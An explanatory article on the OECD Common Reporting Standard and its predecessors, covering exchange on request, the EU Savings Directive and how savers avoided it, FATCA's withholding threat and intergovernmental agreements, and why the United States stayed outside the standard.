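# Automatic exchange of financial account information under the Common Reporting Standard

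## What problem was automatic exchange meant to solve?

Under automatic exchange of financial account information, tax authorities send one another details, every year and in bulk, of the accounts that foreign residents hold in their territory. Most of this exchange follows the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states, developed with the G20 countries in 2014. The standard sets out which accounts banks and other financial institutions must report and what the reports contain. By December 2025, 116 jurisdictions had begun to exchange, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025). The term "jurisdictions" includes territories such as Bermuda and Jersey as well as sovereign states. Before the standard, a tax authority generally had to request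 information about foreign accounts one taxpayer at a time, which was inadequate.

### Income that the home state cannot see

Most states tax their residents on worldwide income. Tax residence usually depends on where a person has a home or spends most of the year. Nationality rarely matters, although the United States also taxes its citizens wherever they live. A resident who earns interest, dividends or capital gains through a foreign bank therefore owes tax at home, just as they would if the bank were domestic. If the bank's country has withheld tax, the home state normally gives credit for it, but many financial centres withhold nothing on interest that their banks pay to foreigners.

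A country can easily pass a law taxing its residents' foreign income, but enforcing it is hard. A tax authority can compel a domestic bank to hand over account records, but it has no such power over a bank in another country. If that country has a strict secrecy law, a banker who voluntarily answers a foreign tax inspector could be committing a crime. For foreign accounts, the authority must therefore rely on the taxpayer's own return and any information it finds by chance.

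A resident might keep 1 million euros in an undeclared foreign account that earns 4 per cent, or 40,000 euros, a year. If the home state taxes that income at 45 per cent and no one has withheld tax abroad, the state loses 18,000 euros a year. Left alone for twenty years, the account grows to about 2.19 million euros, while the same sum held by a saver who declares the income, and so keeps only 2.2 per cent a year after tax, grows to about 1.55 million. If the original million was also undeclared income, the state had already lost up to 450,000 euros in tax on it.

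### Exchange on request

Tax treaties had long offered a partial remedy. Many of them follow Article 26 of the OECD's Model Tax Convention, a template for treaties between two states. The OECD's commentary on that article (OECD 2012) describes three ways of exchanging information. In exchange on request, one tax authority asks another about a specific case. In spontaneous exchange, an authority passes on something it has learned in its own investigations and supposes another state will want. For example, an inspector auditing a local firm might find that it pays a consultant who lives abroad. In automatic exchange, an authority systematically sends whole categories of information, such as payments from its territory to residents of the other state, without being asked.

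Tax treaties already permitted automatic exchange, and the OECD had recommended a standard form for it as early as 1981. But a tax authority could pass on only the information it had, and one that did not tax foreigners' interest had little reason to make its banks work out where each customer was tax resident. In practice, authorities seeking information about hidden accounts relied on requests to their foreign counterparts.

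An OECD example shows how a request works. Tax officials in State A are investigating a Mr X and have indications that he holds undeclared accounts at Bank B in State B. They must first use the ordinary sources available to them at home. Then State A's competent authority, the office that handles information under tax treaties, writes to its counterpart in State B. The letter must identify the taxpayer and explain how the information is relevant to the investigation. Because evaders sometimes put accounts in relatives' names, State A may also ask about accounts of Mr X's wife and two children.

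State B's authority examines the letter. If the purpose is unclear, the two offices consult, but once State A has explained why the information matters, State B may not refuse because it doubts the explanation. It also may not refuse solely because a bank holds the records or because it has no use for them in its own tax system. It obtains the records from Bank B under its domestic powers. Some countries' laws require the authority to notify the account holder before it sends anything, and the holder may then go to court. The OECD offered states an optional clause with default deadlines of two months if the authority already has the information and six months if it must obtain it. A pending court case excuses delay beyond these deadlines.

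Requested information must be "foreseeably relevant" to administering or enforcing the requesting state's taxes. This legal threshold is fairly low, requiring only a reasonable possibility, at the time of the request, that the information will be relevant. It does not matter if the information later proves useless. Older versions of the model article said "necessary"; the OECD changed the wording in 2005 but maintained that the effect stayed the same.

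Under the same test, however, states may not go on "fishing expeditions", which the commentary defines as "speculative requests that have no apparent nexus to an open inquiry or investigation". The expression entered the commentary in 2005, and its meaning was much debated (United Nations, 2014). In 2012 the OECD tried to settle the matter with further guidance and examples. *International tax transparency* (Brodie, 2026) reported that the application of foreseeable relevance to requests was still on the agenda when competent authorities met in Montenegro in October 2026.

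The 2012 examples allowed somewhat broader requests. A request need not name the person if it identifies them in some other way. For instance, State A may send State B a list of foreign credit card numbers whose pattern of use in State A suggests that the cardholders live there, and ask who they are. State A may even ask about a group of unknown people, but then it must describe the group in detail, set out the facts behind the request and the applicable law, give a factual basis for believing that the members have broken that law, and show that the information would help establish whether they have. In the OECD's example, a firm in State B sells an investment product to residents of State A, falsely promising that it removes their income tax. State A has published a warning and found several buyers, none of whom had reported the income, and now asks for the names of the rest.

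The OECD contrasts this with a request that State B is free to refuse. State A, which taxes its residents on worldwide income, asks for the names, birth details and account balances of all its residents with accounts at Bank B. Its only reason is that the bank is known to have many foreign customers. This is a fishing expedition, even though some of those customers may well be evading tax.

The method is circular because an authority makes a request to find out whether someone has a hidden account, but it must already have grounds to suspect a particular person or a defined group. In the OECD's accepted examples of undeclared foreign income, the suspicion starts from some trace at home: an open investigation, card payments in local shops, a tip from a former employee, or a sales campaign aimed at local savers. The million-euro account in the example above leaves no such trace if its owner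 lets the interest accumulate and tells nobody. More careful evaders therefore leave an authority with less evidence to support a request.

The ban on fishing shielded bank customers from searches without suspicion, but it also limited the use of exchange on request. According to the OECD, 139 jurisdictions reported taking part in such exchange in 2024, and their requests concerned at least 32,000 taxpayers worldwide. A few authorities with the necessary staff and experience sent most of the requests. In Asia, five jurisdictions sent 94 per cent of all requests between 2009 and 2022, according to the tax news service RegFollower. Use has since spread a little, with eight jurisdictions accounting for 90 per cent in 2025.

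### Why reports from third parties work

Tax authorities had largely overcome the same difficulty within their own borders long before. Employers report wages, and in many countries banks report interest, whether or not the authority suspects the taxpayer of hiding income. The authority can then compare the taxpayer's return with a figure from someone else.

Suppose the law adds a penalty equal to the unpaid tax. An honest owner of the million-euro account pays 18,000 euros a year, while a dishonest one pays 36,000 if caught and nothing otherwise. Leaving aside shame, caution and the risk of prison, hiding the account saves money on average as long as the chance of detection is below one half, and the chance is far lower than that for an account that only a lucky tip would reveal. Doubling the number of audits would hardly change this, but a report from the bank makes detection of the account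 almost certain, so the owner can expect to pay more by hiding it than by declaring it.

The best-known test of the idea is *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), a field experiment run with the Danish tax administration. Tax inspectors thoroughly audited a random half of a stratified and representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers and deliberately left the other half unaudited. The following year, the administration sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. The audits showed how much taxpayers had understated each kind of income, and the random assignment made it possible to measure how an audit, or the threat of one, changed the next return.

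In a Danish tax audit experiment with a sample of 42,784 taxpayers, the rate of evasion was only between 0.2 and 0.9 per cent on income that a third party also reported, according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Evasion was substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. The letters and the earlier audits increased the amounts people declared themselves but had no effect on the income that third parties reported, presumably because there was hardly anything left to correct. Kleven and colleagues attribute Denmark's low overall rate of evasion to this third-party reporting more than to any moral reluctance to cheat.

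Applying this result to foreign income requires some caution. The experiment randomly assigned audits and letters, but not third-party reporting. Wages and small business income differ in other ways too, so the gap in evasion between them is not purely an effect of reporting. The audits also measured only the evasion that inspectors could find, and Danish inspectors would have had trouble finding accounts in secretive foreign banks. Actual evasion on foreign income may therefore have been higher than the experiment could show, which if anything strengthens the case for getting reports from abroad.

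A more awkward difference is that a bank may have less reason than an employer to report accurately. A Danish employer gains little by lying about an employee's wages, and it wants to deduct them from its own profits. A bank that has built its business on discretion may lose a customer if it reports accurately. The Danish evidence gives good reason to expect that accurate and complete reports will reduce evasion, but it cannot show whether offshore banks will produce them.

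### From the customer to the home tax authority

The Common Reporting Standard applies the domestic method to foreign accounts. The United States had already done this for its own taxpayers with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010. Under the standard, a resident of State A who opens an account at Bank B in State B signs a statement of their tax residence, which the bank checks under prescribed due-diligence rules. After the year ends, Bank B reports the account to State B's tax authority, which sorts the reports from all its banks by country of residence and sends State A those on State A's residents. State A's authority then matches them against its own taxpayers. In the example, it would receive the owner's name, the balance and the 40,000 euros of interest, and could look for that interest in the tax return, without anyone in State A having suspected anything. In substance,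 this is the list of Bank B's customers that State B could refuse to hand over in 2012, and State A now receives such a list every year for every bank the rules cover. The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025) adds that in certain cases the standard also covers accounts of companies and other entities that a taxpayer controls.

The volumes have grown quickly. The blog post Tax Research UK's *Another campaign win, this time to the tune of €5 trillion* (2020) quoted figures from the news agency Reuters for the first two years of large-scale exchange, and the OECD has published the total for 2024:

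| Year of exchange | Accounts | Total assets |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 47 million | 5 trillion euros |
| 2019 | 84 million | 10 trillion euros |
| 2024 | 171 million | almost 13 trillion euros |

That is more than 5,000 accounts for each of the 32,000 taxpayers who were the subject of requests in 2024, though the comparison is inexact because one person can hold several accounts. The gap is just as wide for developing countries. They sent 4,659 requests in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries’ Tax Info Requests* (2026), and in the same year received automatic reports on 53 million accounts worth 2.7 trillion euros. They sent reports on 21 million accounts worth 440 billion euros, so the assets they learned about were worth about six times those they reported.

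The latest worldwide totals are for 2024, but some regional figures are available for 2025. Asian tax authorities received data on 76 million foreign accounts holding 4.1 trillion euros, and RegFollower reported that Latin American authorities received data on more than 5 million accounts holding 463 billion euros. Armenia, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda began exchanging that year, according to the OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025*. The Global Forum, the OECD-hosted body that monitors these exchanges, released the 2024 totals at its plenary meeting in December 2025 and will hold its next plenary in Uganda in December 2026.

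The reported totals measure how much foreign wealth tax authorities can now see, but not how much of it was escaping tax. Banks report an account because its holder lives abroad, whether or not the holder has declared it, so someone who has paid tax on a foreign savings account for thirty years appears in the data alongside someone who never has. A Reuters report quoted by Tax Research UK described the 5 trillion euros of 2018 as assets "previously hidden", which the totals cannot establish. Between 2019 and 2024 the number of accounts roughly doubled while their value rose by less than a third, so the average fell from about 119,000 euros to about 76,000. This suggests that much of the recent growth has come from fairly modest accounts.

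## What did the EU Savings Directive achieve, and how was it avoided?

The European Union began exchanging information on savings automatically in July 2005, nine years before the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard. Its Savings Directive required banks in most member states to report the interest they paid to individuals living elsewhere in the Union. The rules were narrow, and many tax evaders moved their money into forms or places that the rules did not cover. The EU repealed the directive in November 2015. Because the directive took effect on a single day and applied only to some savers, economists could study the avoidance in unusual detail.

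### Interest, individuals and paying agents

The Council of the European Union adopted the *European Directive on the Taxation of Savings* (2003), or Directive 2003/48/EC, in June 2003. The directive required reports from the "paying agent", the business that pays interest to the customer or arranges the payment. This was usually the customer's own bank. If a resident of France held an American company's bonds at a bank in Frankfurt, the Frankfurt bank was the paying agent and the American company did not have to report anything. The bank gave the German authorities the customer's identity, residence, account number and amount of interest, but it did not have to give the balance. Germany then had to send the information to France at least once a year, within six months of the end of the German tax year.

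The bank also had to establish where its customers lived. For those who had become customers before 2004, it could rely on the information it already held. For later customers, it checked a passport or identity card and, if necessary, other documents. A customer with an EU passport who claimed to live outside the Union had to produce a certificate of tax residence from the country where they claimed to live. If they did not, the bank treated them as a resident of the state that had issued the passport.

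The directive counted only individuals as owners. It made some partnerships and similar bodies within the EU act as paying agents themselves when they received interest, but exempted nearly all companies. It also covered only interest, defined quite broadly. Interest that had built up on a bond counted when the owner sold the bond, and so did the gain on selling units in an investment fund if the fund held more than 40 per cent of its assets in debt (25 per cent from 2011). The directive did not cover dividends, gains on shares, pensions or insurance benefits. To avoid disrupting the market, the Council also exempted most bonds issued before March 2001, generally until the end of 2010.

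### Tax without a name

For a transitional period, Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg did not have to report their banks' customers. They could instead deduct tax from the interest and send most of that tax to the customer's home state, while still receiving reports from the other members. Luxembourg had tried to block the reform altogether, according to EU Reporter's account of a report by the Greens, who were Luxembourg's political opponents.

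The transition had no fixed end date and was to last until Switzerland, Liechtenstein, San Marino, Monaco and Andorra agreed to exchange information about interest payments on request, and the Council found that the United States was committed to doing the same. Both steps required unanimity in the Council, so the three states had a vote on when their own exemption would end.

The governments knew that savers might move their money out of the EU. They therefore made the start of the directive depend on equivalent measures in those five European countries and in ten dependent or associated territories, including Jersey and the Cayman Islands. All fifteen took part from 1 July 2005. Hemmelgarn and Nicodème (2009), in *Tax Co-ordination in Europe*, list four of them as reporting customers, including the Cayman Islands, and eleven as withholding tax, including Switzerland.

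Suppose the undeclared million-euro account, with its 40,000 euros of yearly interest and 18,000 euros of unpaid tax, was in Switzerland. Under the directive, the amounts were as follows:

| Interest paid | Rate | Withheld (euros) | Sent to home state (euros) | Kept by Switzerland (euros) | Owner's saving from not declaring (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2005 to June 2008 | 15% | 6,000 | 4,500 | 1,500 | 12,000 |
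| July 2008 to June 2011 | 20% | 8,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| From July 2011 | 35% | 14,000 | 10,500 | 3,500 | 4,000 |

The home state received its 75 per cent without learning the owner's name. The owner could avoid the deduction by authorising the bank to report the interest or, in some places, by presenting a certificate from the home tax authority. The owner would then owe the full 18,000 euros at home, so even at 35 per cent, hiding the account cost less than declaring it. The withholding also did not recover any tax evaded on the original million. An owner who declared the income but still had tax withheld received the usual credit at home, and a refund if the home state's tax was lower.

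### The fall in Swiss deposits

Since honest customers could avoid the withholding tax at no extra cost, it burdened only people who did not want their home state to know about the account. Johannesen (2014), in *Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits*, used this to estimate how evaders had responded. Using quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, he compared the Swiss deposits of residents of the 15 older EU states with those of residents of countries outside the EU. The main comparison covers 2003 to 2007, and some versions allow for differences in income, trade, interest rates and exchange rates. He left out deposits registered to owners in offshore centres, many of which probably belonged to shell companies.

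Until 2005, the Swiss bank deposits of EU residents and non-EU residents had grown at a similar pace. Those of EU residents then fell by 30 to 40 per cent relative to the others, almost entirely between April and September 2005. In Luxembourg, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man the fall was mostly between 15 and 30 per cent, though some estimates were smaller and statistically insignificant. The response is large for a tax that took 15 per cent of the interest, especially as the figures include deposits of companies and honest savers, who had no reason to move their money. Johannesen calculates that if evaders had owned half of EU residents' Swiss deposits, they would have reduced theirs by 60 to 80 per cent.

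Little of this money seems to have returned to its owners' home countries. Greece taxed interest at 10 per cent, so a Greek evader could save tax by moving money from Switzerland to a Greek bank, while a Danish evader would face a rate of up to 47 per cent at home. If repatriation explained the fall, deposits from low-tax countries should have fallen more. One estimate put the fall at about 40 per cent for a tax rate like Greece's and 33 per cent for one like Denmark's, but the difference was far from statistically significant. With only about 25 countries in the sample, this test could easily have missed a moderate amount of repatriation. Swiss government figures provide more direct evidence. Customers allowed banks to report only about 6 per cent of the interest in 2005 and 11 per cent in 2007, and some of the customers who did so had probably been declaring it all along.

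An earlier assessment by Hemmelgarn and Nicodème, two economists at the European Commission, found no measurable effect on savings. Their data were much poorer, as they acknowledged. Their figures on households' interest income included interest from domestic banks and covered only a year or two after the directive began. In one regression, measuring a country's size by its GDP instead of its population turned a significant positive effect into an insignificant negative one. They also looked at deposit data from the Bank for International Settlements, but only for EU residents, so they had no non-EU group for comparison. That matters because total foreign deposits in Switzerland grew faster after July 2005 than before, which hid the fall among EU residents. The null result is therefore weak evidence against the response that Johannesen found.

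### The ways round

The owner of a Swiss account could avoid the directive's withholding tax without moving the money. Banks applied the directive to the immediate owner of an account, so the account holder could buy a company in Panama and transfer the account to it. The bank then had a Panamanian customer and withheld nothing. Johannesen estimates that the directive raised Swiss deposits held through Panama by 64 to 129 per cent, depending on the comparison, but he found no significant change for the British Virgin Islands, another popular place for shell companies.

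Martínez-Toledano and Roussille (2024), in *Tax Evasion and the "Swiss Cheese" Regulation*, found the same pattern in Swiss National Bank data on fiduciary deposits, which a Swiss bank places with a foreign bank on a customer's behalf. The share of these deposits held directly by EU residents fell from about 25 per cent in 2004 to 15 per cent in 2005. The share held from other non-haven countries rose only slightly, from 25.5 to 27 per cent, so most of the EU decline was matched by a rise in the share held from tax havens.

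*Offshore financial activity and tax policy* (Caruana-Galizia and Caruana-Galizia, 2016) used a database leaked from two firms in 2013 to compare offshore entities with EU owners and those with other owners. Growth in the number of EU-owned entities slowed immediately after the directive took effect, while growth in the others remained stable. Owners from outside the EU replaced EU owners, at least on paper, and entities shifted to territories that did not cooperate with the EU. The two firms' clients may not be typical, but the timing agrees with the bank data.

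Other savers moved their accounts. *European Union Savings Tax Directive* (2008), by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, named Singapore and Dubai as possible destinations. Johannesen had usable figures for only two offshore centres outside the agreements, Panama and Macao. In the estimates he considers more reliable, EU residents' deposits there rose by roughly 280 to 340 per cent. They had started from almost nothing, so in money terms the increase was far smaller than the fall in Switzerland and the other cooperating centres. He had no comparable data for Hong Kong, so the total moved to other territories is unknown.

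Investors could also keep the account in their own name and sell the assets that paid interest. Martínez-Toledano and Roussille examined the foreign securities that customers held at Swiss banks. Between October 2004, when Switzerland signed its agreement with the EU, and July 2005, interest-bearing securities fell from 47 to 38 per cent of foreigners' portfolios. By December 2007 the figure was 26 per cent, against 42 per cent for Swiss residents, who were not subject to the tax and had previously invested in much the same way. The data do not separate EU residents from other foreigners, but if the others invested like the Swiss, the figure for EU residents had dropped to about 16 per cent. Shares were riskier than bonds, but the new tax did not apply to their dividends.

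Returns on old bonds, which were exempt from the tax, suggest that it was easy to avoid. If evaders had badly needed these bonds, they should have bid up their prices and accepted lower returns than on other bonds. Klautke and Weichenrieder, whose work Johannesen summarises, found no such difference. Evaders probably had other ways to avoid the tax, so they did not have to pay extra for an exempt bond.

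### How much the directive reached

Hemmelgarn and Nicodème's figures add up to about 550 million euros that the withholding states and territories sent to EU members in 2006, including 256 million from Switzerland. Switzerland passed on 75 per cent of the tax it withheld, and the rate was 15 per cent, so Swiss banks must have taxed about 2.3 billion euros of interest. At a return of 4 per cent, this would correspond to savings of about 57 billion euros. Martínez-Toledano and Roussille estimate that EU residents held far more than this in Switzerland, with their wealth there growing from about 700 billion dollars in 2002 to 1,300 billion in 2013. They also estimate that the directive raised an average of only 104 million dollars a year. That is hard to reconcile with the Swiss payments for 2006, but the revenue was small on either figure.

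By their calculation, the directive caused 8 per cent of this wealth to be taxed or declared in 2006 and 27 per cent in 2013, leaving 73 per cent untaxed and undeclared. These percentages are approximate because the Swiss authorities published the interest on the accounts but not their value, and the calculation may miss honest savers who held only shares. Those who paid or declared were not the very rich, since their average declared wealth was below the average financial wealth of the top 1 per cent in their home countries.

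Most of the increase after 2006 came from people declaring their accounts. The directive's rising withholding rate may have contributed, but several governments were also offering amnesties, and Switzerland was signing new treaties to exchange information on request. Martínez-Toledano and Roussille compared countries over time and found that declarations were most strongly associated with financial incentives, such as amnesties, and least strongly with the new treaties.

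The states that exchanged names could report their totals in two formats, which did not always agree. For 2006, Denmark's total was 1.16 million euros in one format and 415 million in the other, according to Hemmelgarn and Nicodème.

### Amendment and repeal

The European Commission proposed changes in 2008, but the member states took until March 2014 to adopt them. The Commission referred to Johannesen's findings 18 times in its 2012 evaluation, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Economist spots tax haven loophole in EU legislation*. The accounting firm KPMG, in its *Euro Tax Flash* (2014), attributed the final consent of all member states to the progress the Commission had apparently made in talks with Switzerland and the other outside countries.

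The amendment, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2014/48/EU* (2014), required paying agents to look through certain companies, trusts and similar arrangements to the people behind them. It also extended the rules to more investment funds, life insurance contracts and other products that resembled interest-bearing savings, but not to ordinary dividends. Member states had until January 2016 to change their laws, and the new rules would have applied from 2017.

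The G20 finance ministers endorsed the OECD's global standard in September 2014, and in October the Commission said it intended to repeal the Savings Directive. The new standard covered the same interest income and much more, so keeping both would have made banks report the same accounts under two sets of rules.

The replacement, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2014/107/EU* (2014), requires banks to report account balances, certain insurance contracts and the people who control certain entities. In 2008, the Tax Justice Network had asked the EU to cover companies, trusts and all investment income and to abolish the withholding option, and the directive does much of this. The Common Reporting Standard also requires participating states to send information and does not let them send money instead. The only gap the EU could not close by changing its own law was geographic,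 because banks in Singapore or Panama were outside its jurisdiction.

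## How did FATCA turn foreign banks into reporters for the United States?

The United States, like the EU, could not give orders to a bank in Singapore or Panama, but it could tax the money the bank received from America. Congress did so in March 2010 through FATCA, the revenue-raising part of a law meant to create jobs. Foreign financial institutions had to report their American customers or lose 30 per cent of the payments they received from US investments.

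An earlier voluntary US scheme had worked badly. Foreign banks that joined agreed to record which customers were American, report their income and withhold tax. The Swiss bank UBS joined in 2001, and in 2009 it paid 780 million dollars to settle claims that it had fraudulently hidden American clients from the US government.

### The 30 per cent tax

Sections 1471 to 1474 of the Internal Revenue Code contain the main rules. A foreign bank, custodian or investment firm avoids FATCA's withholding tax by signing an agreement with the US Treasury. It must then identify which of its accounts belong to US persons and report them every year, giving the holder's name, address and taxpayer number, the account number, the balance, and the total receipts and withdrawals. If the holder is a foreign company with a substantial American owner, the bank must name the owner as well. Transferring an account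 to a Panamanian company had been enough to escape the EU's Savings Directive, but it would not be enough under FATCA if the bank followed the rules. The act exempts an individual's deposit accounts at a bank if they total 50,000 dollars or less.

US persons include American citizens wherever they live, and estimates of the number living abroad range from 5.7 to 9 million. Someone born in Boston whose French parents took her home to Lyon as a baby is normally a US citizen, so her bank in Lyon may have to report her savings to the United States.

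Suppose a bank in a secrecy jurisdiction receives 100 million dollars a year in interest on US bonds, which foreign investors normally receive free of US tax. If the bank refuses to sign a FATCA agreement, the American payers must withhold 30 million dollars. The tax applies to the whole payment, regardless of the bank's costs. If the bank borrowed the money to buy the bonds and pays 90 million dollars in interest on the loans, its profit of 10 million dollars becomes a loss of 20 million.

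If the bonds belong to the bank's customers, the tax reduces the customers' income instead, even if none of them is American. A Brazilian with 1 million dollars in US bonds yielding 4 per cent would lose 12,000 dollars a year because the bank refused to sign, and could avoid the loss by moving to a bank that had signed. A bank would need very profitable American clients to make up for losing such customers.

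As enacted, the tax also applied to the proceeds of selling US securities. A bank that bought a bond for 1 million dollars and sold it for 1.01 million would have lost 303,000 dollars to the tax on a gain of 10,000. In 2018, before this part had taken effect, the Treasury proposed dropping it.

A bank could not easily avoid the tax by receiving its US income through another foreign bank, because the act required participating banks to deduct 30 per cent from "passthru payments" (those attributable to US income) to any bank that had not signed. In principle, a bank could still refuse to sign and give up American investments, both its own and its customers', but few international banks could do without access to the United States, the world's largest financial centre.

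Under the Savings Directive, customers could remain anonymous by paying a withholding tax. FATCA's withholding tax was a penalty on the bank. Customers could not stay anonymous by paying it, because the act required the bank to close an account if local law prevented the bank from reporting it and the holder would not waive that protection.

### Secrecy laws and agreements between governments

Many banks could not legally do what the act demanded. Reporting customers to a foreign government could violate data-protection and confidentiality laws at home, as a legal commentary on Mondaq pointed out, and so could closing their accounts. A bank in such a country could break its own country's law or pay the American tax. (Court challenges based on privacy belong with the later discussion of data protection.)

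France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom negotiated a solution with the United States, which the six governments published in February 2012 as the *Joint Statement regarding an Intergovernmental Approach to Improving International Tax Compliance*. This approach is now called Model 1. Each partner country would pass a law requiring its banks to report American customers to its own tax authority, which would forward the reports to the United States under an existing tax treaty. The banks would then be obeying domestic law. In return, the United States would exempt that country's banks from the withholding tax and the duty to close accounts, and would supply information about the partner's residents. The United States could give up the tax because FATCA's aim, according to the statement, was "to achieve reporting, not to collect withholding tax".

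Banks could still face the 30 per cent tax. Under the Treasury's template for reciprocal agreements, *Model 1A IGA Reciprocal, Preexisting TIEA or DTC* (2014), the United States notifies the partner's authority if it finds that a bank is seriously breaking the rules. The authority must then apply its own law and penalties to the bank. If the problem persists for 18 months, the United States treats the bank as non-participating, which exposes it to the tax again.

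Japan and Switzerland agreed a different arrangement, Model 2, with the Treasury in June 2012, according to the securities depository Clearstream (2012). Under Model 2, banks report directly to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Swiss banks need the American customer's consent, according to the Swiss government page *FATCA agreement* (State Secretariat for International Finance, 2026). If a customer refuses, the IRS has to ask the Swiss authorities for the details. Since 2019 it has been able to make such requests for groups of customers, covering cases from June 2014 onwards. Model 2 thus keeps a form of exchange on request for customers who do not cooperate, though the IRS no longer needs a tip to know that they exist.

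Switzerland receives no automatic data in return. It signed a reciprocal Model 1 agreement in June 2024. The Swiss government's *Switzerland and United States agree on mutual exchange of financial account data* (2024) gave 2027 as the expected start. The government later postponed the start to 2028 and then, in June 2026, to January 2029 at the earliest, according to KPMG's *Switzerland* (2026).

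FATCA agreements covered 113 countries by 2022, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute. The effect of the threat is hard to separate from that of the concessions, because the agreements also lowered banks' costs and in many cases promised partner countries some information in return. But reciprocity cannot explain why Switzerland was willing to send data for years without receiving any.

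### From American customers to all foreign customers

The European governments wanted similar information about their own residents. In the February 2012 statement, they and the United States promised to work with the OECD on turning FATCA into a common model for automatic exchange. They repeated this aim that July, when they published the first model agreement alongside the U.S. Treasury's *Joint Communique*.

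Acting quickly also made practical sense, because banks around the world were paying for systems to find American customers and could adapt them to look for customers from other countries. The OECD's *Four Steps to Implement the Standard* notes that many governments wanted to make further use of this investment. In Cunningham's *OECD answers your questions about the global automatic exchange standard*, Achim Pross, who was in charge of the OECD's work on information exchange, recalled "a strong steer from both government and business" to build on FATCA.

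The G20 finance ministers endorsed the new Common Reporting Standard in February 2014 and the full version, with its commentaries, in September. In October, 45 jurisdictions signed an agreement to start exchanging account information in 2017, according to the *International Exchange of Information Manual* of HMRC, the UK tax authority.

Much of the standard comes directly from the Model 1 agreements. It covers largely the same kinds of institution and account, and requires institutions to make similar checks on customers and report almost the same details. The computer format for sending the data is also nearly identical. The *Summary Comparison of the Model Competent Authority Agreement*, a 2014 meeting paper, compares the two sets of rules clause by clause, and most of the changes it lists follow from three decisions.

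The first was to report people by tax residence instead of citizenship. Banks no longer had to search their records for a customer's nationality or place of birth, which under FATCA could indicate that the customer was American. For existing individual customers, they could rely on a documented home address, a method the OECD adapted from the Savings Directive. Under the CRS, the woman in Lyon is a domestic customer, so her French bank does not report her to anyone abroad.

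The OECD also wrote the CRS for many partner countries instead of one. If a customer supplied no documents, FATCA could require the bank to treat the account as American by default. Under the CRS, the customer could be from any of dozens of countries, so the bank had no obvious place to send a report, and undocumented accounts needed a separate rule. The CRS also dropped FATCA's 50,000-dollar exemption for individuals. The number of partners has grown steadily. The United Kingdom, for instance, exchanged with 62 jurisdictions in 2018 and 88 in 2025, according to the OECD.

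Finally, the CRS has no equivalent of FATCA's 30 per cent withholding tax, so a government that stays out does not expose its banks to a comparable penalty. Few countries other than the United States could have made such a threat credible, since a bank can give up Danish or Portuguese investments far more easily than American ones. The CRS depends instead on governments' willingness to enforce the rules against their own banks, and a country that wants data normally has to collect and send it too.

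### What the United States sends back

Model 1 agreements come in reciprocal and non-reciprocal versions, and only the reciprocal one obliges the United States to send information in return. The Treasury decides case by case which countries may have the reciprocal version. Schreiber explained in the *Journal of Accountancy* that these countries must have a suitable treaty with the United States and be able to keep the data confidential.

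Even the reciprocal version is lopsided, because the partner country must collect new information about Americans, while the United States passes on information that its domestic law already requires banks to report. That law mainly covers income from American sources, so it leaves out much of what a foreign tax authority would want to know. The table compares what each side sends about the other's taxpayers under the Model 1A IGA, besides names and account numbers.

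| Type of account | Sent by the United States | Sent by the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Individual's deposit account | Interest, if more than 10 dollars a year | Balance and interest |
| Company's deposit account | Nothing | Balance and interest |
| Individual's custody account with US shares | US dividends and other reportable US income | Balance, all income and sale proceeds |
| Individual's custody account with only non-US securities | Nothing | Balance, all income and sale proceeds |
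| Shell company's account in which the taxpayer is the hidden owner | Nothing about the owner | Owner's name, balance and income |

The owner of the undeclared million-euro account could therefore move it to the United States and choose how much the home state would learn. If the owner opened a deposit account in their own name, the home state might receive a report of the 40,000 euros of interest. An inspector could tax that income and roughly estimate the balance. But if the owner bought European bonds through an American broker, or opened the account in the name of a company in the British Virgin Islands, the home state would receive no automatic report linking them to the money.

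The IRS does not share all the information it collects about foreigners' accounts with other governments. Until 2013, American banks had to report deposit interest paid to foreign individuals only if those individuals lived in Canada. Regulations issued in 2012 extended the duty to residents of other jurisdictions that have a suitable information exchange agreement with the United States. The IRS's *Updated Lists of Jurisdictions Under Deposit Interest Rules* (2022) named more than 90 jurisdictions with such agreements, but only 51 that the US authorities had approved to receive the data automatically. The 51 did not include China, Japan, Switzerland, Hong Kong or the Cayman Islands, although the Cayman Islands have no income tax and would have little use for the data. The Treasury approved Costa Rica and Thailand in December 2024, according to KPMG's *Rev. Proc. 2024-42* (2024).

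In the reciprocal agreements, the US government acknowledges that the exchange should become more equal. It undertakes to pursue new regulations and support legislation to that end, but it cannot promise that Congress will pass any. When the first model agreements appeared, International Adviser reported that Germany might insist on reciprocity, while bills before Congress could obstruct the reporting by American banks that reciprocity required.

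### Why the United States stayed out

In July 2014 the OECD still counted the United States and China among the jurisdictions committed to the CRS, though neither had a date for its first exchange. When Cunningham asked about the two countries, Pross replied, "I would not read too much into it." China began exchanging in 2018, but the United States never did. The OECD's *Automatic Exchange of Information (AEOI): Status of Commitments* (2025) mentions the United States only in a note about its FATCA exchanges and its political commitment to make them more equal.

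The United States had little to gain by joining the CRS. ICI, the trade association of American investment funds, argued in 2014 that FATCA already supplied the information the country needed, and would do so sooner. The CRS would also have missed many US citizens abroad, since it identifies people only by tax residence. Although these arguments came from the industry, they explain a good deal about the government's position. Other countries generally have to report foreigners' accounts to learn about their own residents' accounts abroad. The United States already had that information, so membership would mostly have meant new duties for American banks.

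The United States has refused to join the CRS, and critics call it a tax haven as a result. Parrinello lists such refusals among the loopholes in the CRS, and the American refusal matters most because so much of the world's money is in the United States. According to *What the Common Reporting Standard Reports*, from IMI Daily, a news site for people seeking residence or citizenship abroad, non-Americans can hold assets in the United States with far less automatic disclosure than almost anywhere else.

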